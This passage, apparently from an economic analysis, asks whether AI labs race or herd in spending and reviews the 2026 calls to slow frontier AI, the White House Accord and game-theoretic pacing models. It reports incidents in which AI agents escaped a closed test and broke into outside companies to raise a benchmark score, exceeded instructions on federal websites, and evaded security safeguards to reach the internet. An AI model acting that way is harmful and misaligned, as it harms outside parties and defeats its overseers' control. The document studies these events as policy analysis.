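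Standing among other founders is the only one of these motives that is clearly reputational. Meta's board described Zuckerberg as "synonymous with Meta" and wrote that hostility toward the company is often transferred to him, but it was justifying the cost of his bodyguards, so this isn't evidence that he fears embarrassment over AI. Still, money may matter less to him than the formula for avoided blame assumes. His shares were worth about $226 billion at the end of 2025, so losing $1 billion would hardly change his life, and being remembered as the founder who missed AI might bother him much more.

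Altman's position is almost the reverse. He had no direct stake in OpenAI at the time of its 2025 restructuring, so he would have lost nothing as a shareholder from a bad investment. Under the earlier rule, the less of the company an executive owns, the more weight her fear of blame carries, and with no shares that weight would be unlimited. A founder with no stake and a board that can fire him could therefore have more reason to herd than many hired managers. But OpenAI has often announced larger plans than its rivals, and copying protects executives from blame only when they do what others have already done. If Altman is protecting a reputation, it is probably one for boldness, which gives him a reason to outspend the others.

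The founder objection is therefore strong in Meta's case. It is weaker for Alphabet, where the founders control the votes but a hired manager runs the company, and it doesn't apply to Microsoft or Amazon.

### What executives mean by the risk of underinvesting

Pichai said on Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Suppose building too little would cost *U* and building too much would cost *O*. If the chance of strong demand is *p*, an executive should build when *pU* is greater than (1 − *p*)*O*. If *U* is three times *O*, she should build whenever *p* is above 25%.

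This works whatever *U* stands for, whether the profit Alphabet would lose to a rival, the profit from customers it had to turn away, or the damage to Pichai's own standing. He did have some standing to protect. In February 2024, after Google withdrew a Gemini feature that had produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, some analysts openly asked whether he should stay on as CEO.

His reasons, however, were about the company. He said that surplus infrastructure would last a long time and that Alphabet could find other uses for it. This claim about cost is only partly convincing, because most of Alphabet's recent infrastructure spending has gone on servers and networking equipment, which wear out much sooner than buildings. He also gave a competitive reason, that failing to invest at the frontier had a much larger downside than overinvesting.

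Zuckerberg came closer to the language of herding that same month. He told Bloomberg there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding and might look back to find they had all spent billions more than necessary. But he thought each company was being rational, because one that fell behind would be "out of position" in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. This is nearly a description of a prisoner's dilemma. Managers who were herding would also overspend together, but each would be protecting her own reputation rather than her company's position.

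In September 2025, on the podcast *Access*, Mark Zuckerberg compared two mistakes Meta could make. It could misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, or it could plan for superintelligence in five years and again be out of position when it arrived in three. The word "position" suggests a race, though a company with no close rivals could also regret preparing too slowly for a very valuable product.

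Executives gave a wider range of reasons in 2026. In October, Jassy cited both a race in which Amazon had to keep its lead and customers' unfilled orders. Amodei saw buying too much computing as the greater danger, and warned in February that it could bankrupt Anthropic. A lab leader who was copying rivals to protect his reputation would be unlikely to draw attention to the main risk they shared. Yet by November, Anthropic had taken on enormous computing commitments. Rapid growth in its sales could explain the change, but so could pressure to match its rivals.

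More specific statements from executives would help to distinguish the explanations. An executive in a race should be able to name the customers or researchers she would lose and explain why she couldn't win them back later. If she is meeting demand, she should be able to give the prices and contract lengths that make the investment profitable. A remark such as "if we're wrong, everyone else will be wrong too" would be evidence of herding, because it shows her taking comfort in others making the same mistake.

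Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, came close to this in July 2007. He said of the bank's loans for corporate buyouts that while the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". He expected the boom to end, but kept lending. Even this remark is ambiguous, because a bank that stopped lending would have lost clients to its competitors. Prince resigned that November after heavy losses on mortgages, less than a week after the head of Merrill Lynch left for similar reasons, so failing at the same time as other banks didn't save either man's job.

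Investors could learn more by asking executives what size of budget would make overinvesting the greater risk. Some limit must exist, since no company can profitably build forever. Alphabet plans to spend nearly four times as much in 2026 as it did in the year Pichai made his remark. If he still thinks underinvesting is the greater risk, he should be able to point to a prize or a customer base that has grown enough to justify the increase. An executive who can't name any limit might be following her peers, but she might also just be too optimistic.

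### Fund managers and lenders

Investors have a more obvious reason to herd, because clients may leave a fund manager who trails her benchmark, such as an index of large companies.

Suppose AI companies make up 30% of her benchmark. She thinks their shares are equally likely to rise or fall 40% over the next year, while everything else will gain 5%. The table compares leaving AI companies out with holding them at the index's 30% weight.

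| Her choice | AI shares rise | AI shares fall | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Leave them out** | Trails by 10.5 points | Leads by 13.5 points | Leads by 1.5 points |
| **Match the index** | Level | Level | Level |

Leaving them out is better for her clients on average and less risky. But she has an even chance of trailing the index badly, and a client who leaves after one bad year won't see her proved right in the next. If she matches the index, she may lose a lot of her clients' money without looking worse than anyone else.

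This happened to some investors in the dot-com boom. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, a hedge fund company, avoided most technology shares and lost clients as prices rose. It announced its closure in March 2000, within three weeks of the market's peak. Tony Dye, a prominent British fund manager who had warned for years that shares were overpriced, lost his job at about the same time.

Other investors bought technology shares for profit. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) found that hedge funds held a lot of these shares during the boom and sold many of them before their prices fell. Hedge fund managers usually earn a share of their funds' profits, so they may have bought shares they thought were overpriced, expecting to sell them in time. An investor who owns AI shares despite private doubts could be doing the same.

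Lenders can also protect their reputations by moving together. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, modeled bankers who hide bad loans by continuing to lend, because admitting losses alone would make them look incompetent. When many banks have losses at once, observers put more of the blame on the economy. Bankers then admit their losses and tighten lending at the same time, much like executives who wait for a shared shock before closing bad projects.

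There is little direct evidence of reputational herding in AI. The Nvidia financing consortium that Hoffman described also includes BlackRock, Brookfield and Goldman Sachs. Its members may be copying one another, but a $500 billion plan is too large for most lenders to take on alone, and lenders ordinarily share large deals to limit risk. The fund managers who told Bank of America that companies were investing too much would look much more like reputational herders if they still held AI shares in the same proportion as the index, but the survey result doesn't show what they held.

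### How a herd can pay for a race

A company receives no money when investors buy its existing shares from each other. Herding among investors helps pay for data centers only when companies sell new shares or borrow, or when high share prices make it easier for them to do so. Alphabet sold new shares and borrowed in 2026, so it now depends on such investors to some extent. Funds that track bond indexes also buy corporate debt. These indexes usually give more weight to companies with more debt, so a company that borrows heavily can attract more money from the funds. The funds follow a rule, so they would buy the bonds even if their managers didn't fear blame.

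Cheap money can make firms spend more in a real race. In the earlier contest for a $3 trillion prize, each of the four firms spends about $0.56 trillion. Suppose investors are so afraid of missing out that they offer terms on which a dollar of computing costs each firm only 75 cents. Each firm then spends $0.75 trillion, and together they spend the entire value of the prize. Each still has a one-in-four chance of winning and expects the same net gain of about $0.19 trillion, while the investors together lose $0.75 trillion.

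Each firm in this example is making its best response to the others, not herding, and its executives could honestly describe their situation as a race. The extra third of spending comes entirely from the investors, so a test of executives' motives alone would miss it.

The effect would be larger for a lab that spends everything it can raise. Its spending would rise and fall with investors' enthusiasm even if its own estimate of the prize never changed. Andy Wu, a professor at Harvard Business School, says in Harvard's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* that the labs and the specialist companies that rent out AI chips are the most exposed to this. Some of those companies have borrowed to build data centers on the assumption that OpenAI will pay them later, which it can do only if its revenue grows fast enough. Wu thinks they could fail if AI grows more slowly than they hope, even if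 it still grows fast.

He considers the largest technology companies mostly safe because they have plenty of customers besides AI companies. Their survival is still mostly safe, but Alphabet would probably have to build more slowly if investors refused to fund its plans, whatever Pichai thought about the race.

Wu also argues that if investors stay confident in a new technology for long enough, it may have time to become profitable. This gives them a reason to follow one another that has nothing to do with reputation. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion from each of three lenders to reach profitability, and will fail if any of them refuses. Each lender should lend if both of the others will and refuse otherwise, as in a stag hunt. All three could be confident, well informed and indifferent to blame, and still all lend or all refuse.

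It is therefore plausible that labs are racing while their funders herd, and this fits the evidence better than the idea that founders such as Zuckerberg are afraid of being blamed. But investors haven't all acted alike. In 2026 many sold shares in companies that were spending heavily, and some of Nvidia's customers had trouble getting loans while others borrowed huge sums. Lenders' own records would be better evidence. If senior managers approved a loan against their analysts' advice because competing lenders were taking part, that would suggest herding, unless the managers could show that those lenders' money made the loan safer.

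## The calls to slow down in 2026 as a test

If executives keep up with rivals mainly because they are afraid to stand apart, they should slow down readily once somebody prominent goes first. If they are racing, they should endorse a slowdown but carry on until every lab is required to slow down. In September 2026 the head of a leading lab called for a slower pace and three rivals agreed with him the same day, so their words can be compared with what their companies did over the next 12 weeks.

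### From the Hugging Face breach to September 12

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and data sets. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

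The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared the same month. It had support from lab leaders. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The statement asked for tools that could slow the whole industry but didn't ask any lab to slow down.

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller lab, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that the others know it, and so on. Firms in a stag hunt need something like this because each will hold back only if it expects the others to, but it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm does better by racing whatever the others do.

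On August 18, OpenAI gave details of its pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would work toward shared standards but "will act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI didn't answer a question about when the slowdown began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how much time it gave up.

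Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. Berkowitz lists the responses. An hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details needed work.

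### What Amodei promised and what he left to others

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face breach might be able to take over the entire internet.

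His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that this would need government support because some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

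Anthropic's only unconditional promise therefore did little to slow it down. Evaluators can report that a lab is moving too fast, but they can't make it slow down. They could still make a later agreement easier to reach. In the earlier stag hunt with three rivals, an executive needed to be about 80% sure that each rival would hold back, and evaluators inside the rivals' labs could give her that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, she would keep going even if she were certain that they would hold back, so the agreement would also need penalties.

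### Why four rivals agreed in one day

The sequence looks like a herd changing direction. In the model by Grenadier and colleagues, managers with private doubts wait until something gives them cover, then act together. Musk fits the model best because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, then agreed within an hour.

The others had less need of cover to call for a slowdown. Altman had told reporters in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, and his chief scientist had signed the employees' statement. A Google researcher who also signed the statement listed Hassabis among the leaders who had already supported being able to slow down. That leaves Musk as the main convert, and as a founder with firm control of his company, he had less reason than most executives to fear blame from a board.

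The endorsements also fit a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, every firm wants its rivals to slow down, so every firm has a reason to praise the idea. The same is true in the stag hunt. In the earlier table, an executive who plans to postpone gets 3 if her rival also postpones and 0 if he builds. If she plans to build, she gets 2 if he postpones and 1 if he builds. Either way, she does better if he postpones, so she would call for a joint slowdown whatever she intended to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises made in this position give the other side no information about what the speaker will do. Altman and Hassabis may have been sincere, but their posts aren't evidence of it.

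A firm's position in the race might affect what kind of slowdown it wants. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for pacing. A leader might like rules that preserve the current order. But a trailing lab might also want a limit on the speed of progress, since the limit would bind the leader first and give the others time to catch up. Those aims conflict, but a firm can endorse a slowdown in one line without saying which rule it has in mind.

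The labs might also have been responding to the same events without paying much attention to one another. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models hacked other systems. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were pressing the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

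This is Manski's reflection problem again, with public statements in place of spending. Shared pressure explains well why all four leaders were ready to support a slowdown that month, but not why they did so within nine hours on a Saturday, after years of rarely agreeing on anything. The essay must have prompted the timing, since Musk, Altman and Hassabis all named Amodei. But four responses to the same essay on the same day are closer to one observation than four, and the fact that the essay prompted them isn't evidence that any of the leaders was afraid to speak first.

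### Sacks's challenge and the White House Accord

Late that night, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements would turn out to be an election-season stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favor.

The dare to slow down alone is a poor test of sincerity, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse it even if it wanted everyone to slow down. A lab's acceptance would tell us more. If a lab slowed down alone and put itself at a real disadvantage, that would show either that its situation is less like a prisoner's dilemma than it seems or that it cares about more than its commercial position.

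On September 29, 17 days after the endorsements, the labs signed a joint commitment called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Trump, Amodei, Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Huang. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest spenders on data centers, did not sign.

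The accord calls for four layers of controls at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

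The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone may improve a model. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

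Firms would probably have signed this document under any of the explanations. A racing firm doesn't fall behind if its rivals accept the same audits. An executive who worries about her reputation would not want to be the only one who didn't sign, and a company that fears new laws would much prefer to police itself. The lack of a limit on the pace of development is a little more informative, because leaders of four of the six companies had just endorsed a slower pace. But they may not have been able to get one. A few days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

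### What the labs did on their own

OpenAI stopped training its latest models in late September, for the second time in three months. Condon writes that it did so hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, links the delay to an internal model that got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

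These pauses were unilateral, so they are weak evidence against the simplest version of the race explanation, in which no lab ever slows down alone. OpenAI's own models were causing the trouble, and another breach could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits. Even a company that cared only about winning would pause to fix the problem if continuing looked more expensive.

OpenAI's pauses might have shown how rivals respond when one lab slows down for its own reasons. Anthropic announced a delay, but not until the end of November, and Amodei didn't present it as a response to OpenAI. This is weak evidence that the labs weren't simply waiting for someone else to slow down first. But OpenAI's pauses were partial, and the company was vague about when the first one began, so its rivals may not have known how much they could gain on OpenAI or how safely they could slow down too.

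Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That suggests he expected public shareholders to push for speed. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors that same month, so staying private didn't necessarily leave it with less to spend. On the day Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI presented new products that could act more independently.

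Anthropic's steps are better evidence, because no incident forced them. In the second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next models. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will use the time to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work.

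Finally, Anthropic's researchers will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make its successors more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The next table compares what Anthropic is doing alone with what Amodei wants the whole industry to do.

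| Measure | Anthropic alone | Amodei's aim for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Already at work | At every frontier lab |
| Wait before a new model helps to build its successors | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| Extra time for safety work | At least six weeks | A year or two |

This is roughly how a firm in a race would behave if it also took the danger seriously. It does a little alone and asks for a rule that would make everyone do much more. The 14-day wait also delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even if the newest model provided all of that help, a firm that waited 14 days would lose about a week of progress for each new model, and one that waited 60 to 90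 days would lose 30 to 45 days.

The six-week delay is harder to reconcile with an intense race. Amodei called it "very substantial" in an industry where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the main version of Gan's model, a racing lab would accept a delay that long only if it reduced the cumulative hazard by about 11%. Anthropic might believe the extra security work achieves this, but that is a large reduction to expect from six weeks. More likely, the race is less intense than Gan assumes, or delaying one stage of training sets the lab back by much less than six weeks overall, since it can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

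Caution may also help Anthropic hire. In his second essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If slowing down a little attracts recruits in the same way, rivals may copy it. They would be imitating Anthropic to compete for staff, so it wouldn't be reputational herding.

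However, the strategy limits how far Anthropic will slow down, because Amodei thinks it works best for the leading company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to make the race safer, and that this encourages its rivals to run both races too. On both accounts, Anthropic has a reason to accept delays that keep it near the front and to avoid delays that would leave it far behind.

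Fear of standing alone explains Anthropic's conduct less well. The company had gone public earlier in November, which should have made its executives more anxious about comparisons with rivals. Its shares had also dipped below their initial offering price of $83, but Amodei still announced the delay. The shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, at $98.85. One morning's trading could have many causes, but investors gave no sign of punishing a lab for slowing down first.

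Its rivals had not matched the delay by early December. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, but a company gives up much less by proposing limits than by accepting a delay. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, the process Amodei most wanted to slow. Companies also kept releasing new models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and by late that month OpenAI's customers were using GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of a model whose testing OpenAI had partly paused in August.

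### Why the slowdown didn't reach capital spending

When the hyperscalers updated their spending forecasts in October, only Microsoft lowered its forecast, and it did so because of late deliveries, not to slow AI down. Any executives who privately wanted to spend less now had a better excuse than Microsoft's retreat had given them in 2025, because investors were already complaining about the cost and the leaders of four labs had said that AI was moving too fast. Pichai had the best excuse, since Hassabis is also Alphabet's chief scientist. Nobody used the excuse, which counts against reputational herding in spending.

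The October forecasts are weak evidence because the companies had less than two months after Amodei's essay to change course, and they had signed many of the contracts behind those forecasts long before. The leaders of Amazon and Microsoft also had not endorsed the calls to slow down.

A lab can slow its research without spending less. Suppose a training run would use a tenth of a lab's computing capacity, and the lab delays it by six weeks. That frees about 1.2% of the lab's capacity for the year, which it can use for safety research or sell to waiting customers. The lab's bills and its cloud supplier's capital spending stay the same. Steady spending therefore can't show that the labs ignored their own calls to slow down, and it is equally consistent with a race and with ordinary demand.

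Executives will have more room to act on what they said in September when their companies issue their first full forecasts for 2027, early that year. If a company made a cut while customers were still waiting for capacity, weak demand would not easily explain it. Anthropic also has to decide in January whether to start pretraining. If it chose to wait even though a rival had released a much better model by then, that would be stronger evidence against an all-out race than anything its chief executive has written.

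## What would slow a strategic race

A race would explain why Anthropic's rivals didn't match its delay, since a racing firm slows down only when something changes what it gains from speed. Gan's formula for the cut in hazard that makes a lab accept a month's delay is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. A government could try to lower the prize share, *π*, or the value of a head start, *κ*. It could also make each of the *N* labs take into account more than its own share of the danger.

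The table gives Gan's results for three labs. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the differences between rows matter more than the exact percentages.

| Change | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One lab cuts its research to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
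| The winner's prize shrinks by two-thirds, or a head start counts for half as much | 8% | 49% |
| One rule binds every lab but may delay them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| One rule binds every lab, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

### A smaller prize

An ordinary tax on profits might not slow anyone down, even though it shrinks the prize. In the earlier contest among four firms for $3 trillion, each firm does best by spending $0.56 trillion. If firms can deduct that spending, a 50% tax halves both their costs and their winnings, so the best budget stays the same. If they can't deduct it, the best budget falls to $0.28 trillion.

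The labs in Gan's model also wouldn't slow down in response to a tax on everything they earn, because it would take the same fraction from winners and losers. To slow them, the tax would have to fall on what the winner earns beyond the others, for example through a very high rate on profits above some enormous threshold. Executives would have to believe that the government would still collect it years later, when the winner might be powerful enough to have it repealed. Even then, the tax would do little to discourage a founder who mainly wants to be first.

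A company that limits its own gains puts itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, limiting the earliest investors to 100 times what they put in. It dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring, partly to make it easier to raise money.

### A head start that counts for less

A government could instead make it easier for latecomers to catch up. It could require labs to license their best models to rivals after a few months, or make it easy for customers to move their data and AI agents to another supplier. A lab that expected to lose its lead quickly would have less reason to hurry. But customers who can switch easily may respond more to small differences in quality, which would make each improvement more valuable. A licensing rule could also encourage labs to keep their best models for internal use.

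In the extreme version, every lab would publish its discoveries about AI capabilities immediately. Gan finds that this would slow labs as much as a rule binding all of them, for two reasons. No lab could get ahead, so hurrying would win no customers. Each discovery would also speed up all three labs, so each lab would get a third of the benefit of hurrying and bear a third of the danger, and would weigh the two as the whole industry would.

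Gan gives three reasons why openness in practice falls short of this. Labs that publish late keep a head start until they publish. Labs also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. And foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish, an effect Gan's model leaves out.

Private research looks like the hardest of these problems. A secret discovery is most valuable to a lab when all its rivals publish theirs, so each lab would be tempted to hold something back. Preventing this would require monitoring the labs' research, as would limiting research directly.

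### Who bears the danger

Suppose three labs are worth $1 trillion each, and one could gain $20 billion by moving a month faster, but doing so would add a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys all three. The expected loss to the three labs is $30 billion, but the lab counts only its own $10 billion, so it hurries. If it had to pay $20 billion for the risk to the other two, it would wait.

Ordinary liability law can't produce this result, because courts award damages after the harm and this disaster would leave no company to pay them. The lab would have to pay in advance, through compulsory insurance or a risk-based fee, and someone would have to estimate the 1%. Liability should work better for smaller accidents, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. If the same carelessness causes small accidents and large ones, making labs pay for the small ones would also reduce the risk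 of the large ones.

Even if competitors fully accounted for the danger, they would still have a prize to race for, so the chance of catastrophe in Gan's table falls only to 33%.

Safety audits reduce the danger, but racing labs may respond by going faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety work to 25% of its computing, the labs put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe is then 54%, compared with 4% if the labs did the same safety work under a common rule. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would speed up and cancel 26% to 34% of the gain. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, could lower the risk without slowing the race.

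The model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up, because labs in the model lose nothing by taking computing away from customers, whereas real labs need the revenue. Even in the model, the extra safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points.

### One lab's restraint

If one of Gan's three labs alone slows down as much as a common rule would require, it achieves 27% of the rule's reduction in risk. If it cuts its research only to 10% of its computing, it achieves 30% of the reduction that all three would achieve by doing the same. The chance of catastrophe falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three made the cut.

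Since the lab is one of three, these results are only a little worse than its proportional share. Its rivals also slow down somewhat, so they don't cancel out its restraint. With a smaller prize, however, Gan finds that rivals may speed up when one lab slows slightly. Restraint by one lab can therefore reduce the danger modestly, but that lab gives up much of its chance at the prize.

A pledge by all three firms wouldn't hold without enforcement, because each would gain by breaking it. In a stag hunt, where each firm does best by keeping the pledge if the others do, trust would be enough, so it matters how quickly each firm can find out what the others are doing.

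### Noticing that a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm can permanently stop advancing its technology and keep selling what it has. Once the risk is high enough, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too.

If each firm sees immediately what the other does, the race can't continue past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. But if the rival finds out late, it keeps advancing in the meantime, taking customers and adding to the danger. The firm that stops also has to worry that its rival might never stop.

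The following invented example uses their formulas. Each firm's progress raises its own profit by 15% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. While either firm is advancing, disasters occur at a rate of 20% a year, and both firms discount future profits at 10%. If both firms stop, each firm's future profits are worth 10 years of current profit. If both race forever, they are worth 4 years, and a firm that stops while its rival races forever gets 2.5 years. The table shows how sure a firm must be that its rival would follow before stopping first is better than racing forever.

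| Average time for the rival to notice | Confidence needed to stop first |
| --- | --- |
| One month | 21% |
| One year | 28% |
| Two years | 36% |
| Five years | 60% |
| Ten years or more | No level is enough |

Faster monitoring usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh found an exception. A firm might prefer to keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and faster monitoring makes this more attractive. If both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops. In their example, each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other would ever stop. If news of a rival stopping takes six years on average to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop together on a set date. At four and a half years, waiting is attractive enough to ruin that agreement, but stopping first is still too risky, so both race until disaster. At three years, stopping first is worthwhile.

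AI labs would probably notice a rival's pause within months, which puts them near the top of the table. Disagreement about the danger may be a bigger obstacle. If an executive thinks the disaster rate is 5% a year, another year's progress is worth more to her than the risk it adds. She would continue even after seeing her rival stop, so better monitoring wouldn't change her mind. Better evidence about the danger might persuade her to stop.

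### Hidden models

In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that knowledge. When firms pace themselves, they advance together at exactly the same rate as safety knowledge.

Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the firms' full speed, and progress affects profits as before. If both firms race, their profits grow by 5% a year, so pacing together costs each of them 2.5% a year. If the disaster rate is below 2.5%, racing is better for both and pacing can't last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its own 15%, or 7.5% a year. If the disaster rate is above 7.5%, a firm would sometimes slow down even against a rival that never did, so racing without pause is no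 longer an equilibrium. Between the two rates, both firms pace or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 1% and 3%. But in Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by going faster. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, while each of Gan's labs chooses one research share for the whole race.

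A firm can also cheat by improving a model in secret. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead that is hard to close. With a disaster rate of 5% a year, firms in the example could sustain pacing even if each could hide its progress for about eight years.

That is reassuring only because each firm's progress takes little profit from its rival. If a firm's profit instead rose at a rate of 100% a year from its own progress and fell at 95% from its rival's, racing together would still add only 5% a year. But a secret lead would be worth far more, and pacing would break down if firms could hide their progress for more than about seven and a half months. Frontier labs may be closer to this case, because they sell similar products to the same customers and keep some of their strongest models unreleased.

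Evaluators who work inside each lab could reduce this problem by reporting on models before release. Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example. Firms could therefore gain by committing to let such evaluators in. Transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if there is any delay in disclosure, both firms racing is also an equilibrium.

### Limits on computing, speed and risk

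Most proposals for pacing AI would limit every lab instead of changing the prize. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides them into three kinds. Input limits restrict resources, such as the computing power a lab uses for research. Safety gates require a lab to meet a standard before it continues. Speed limits cap progress over a given period. Leicht thinks a lasting system would need all three, introduced in sequence.

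In *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options for pacing US frontier AI development. They think the US government could begin pacing with almost no further preparation, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

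The second is an input limit. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and at least 25% for safety work, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. They would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work, so a lab that disguised capability research as safety work would be giving it to its rivals. Auditors would therefore not have to decide what counts as safety research. In Gan's model, a rule limiting every lab to 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, even without the extra safety work.

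Leicht warns that input limits are easy to measure but seem easy to game. A racing lab would try to have its research counted as customer service, for example by selling computing to a friendly company that does research for it. It would also try to get more from the computing it was still allowed to use. If algorithms became twice as efficient, 5% of its computing would do what 10% did before, so the government would have to keep tightening the limit. Lifland and colleagues would adjust the limit using regular tests of what the models can do.

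The third option is to limit how soon a lab can use a new model for AI research. The lab would have to wait perhaps nine months after it finished training the model, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. This would delay a lab with a better model from using it to extend its lead. The lab would be tempted to declare training finished early and add the important improvements later as minor updates, so auditors would have to decide when an updated model counted as a new one.

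The fourth option is to limit the danger directly. Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company poses, and the government might require that risk to stay below a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best option in principle, because it would reward a company for using a safer method even if it were ten times less efficient. They admit that risk estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

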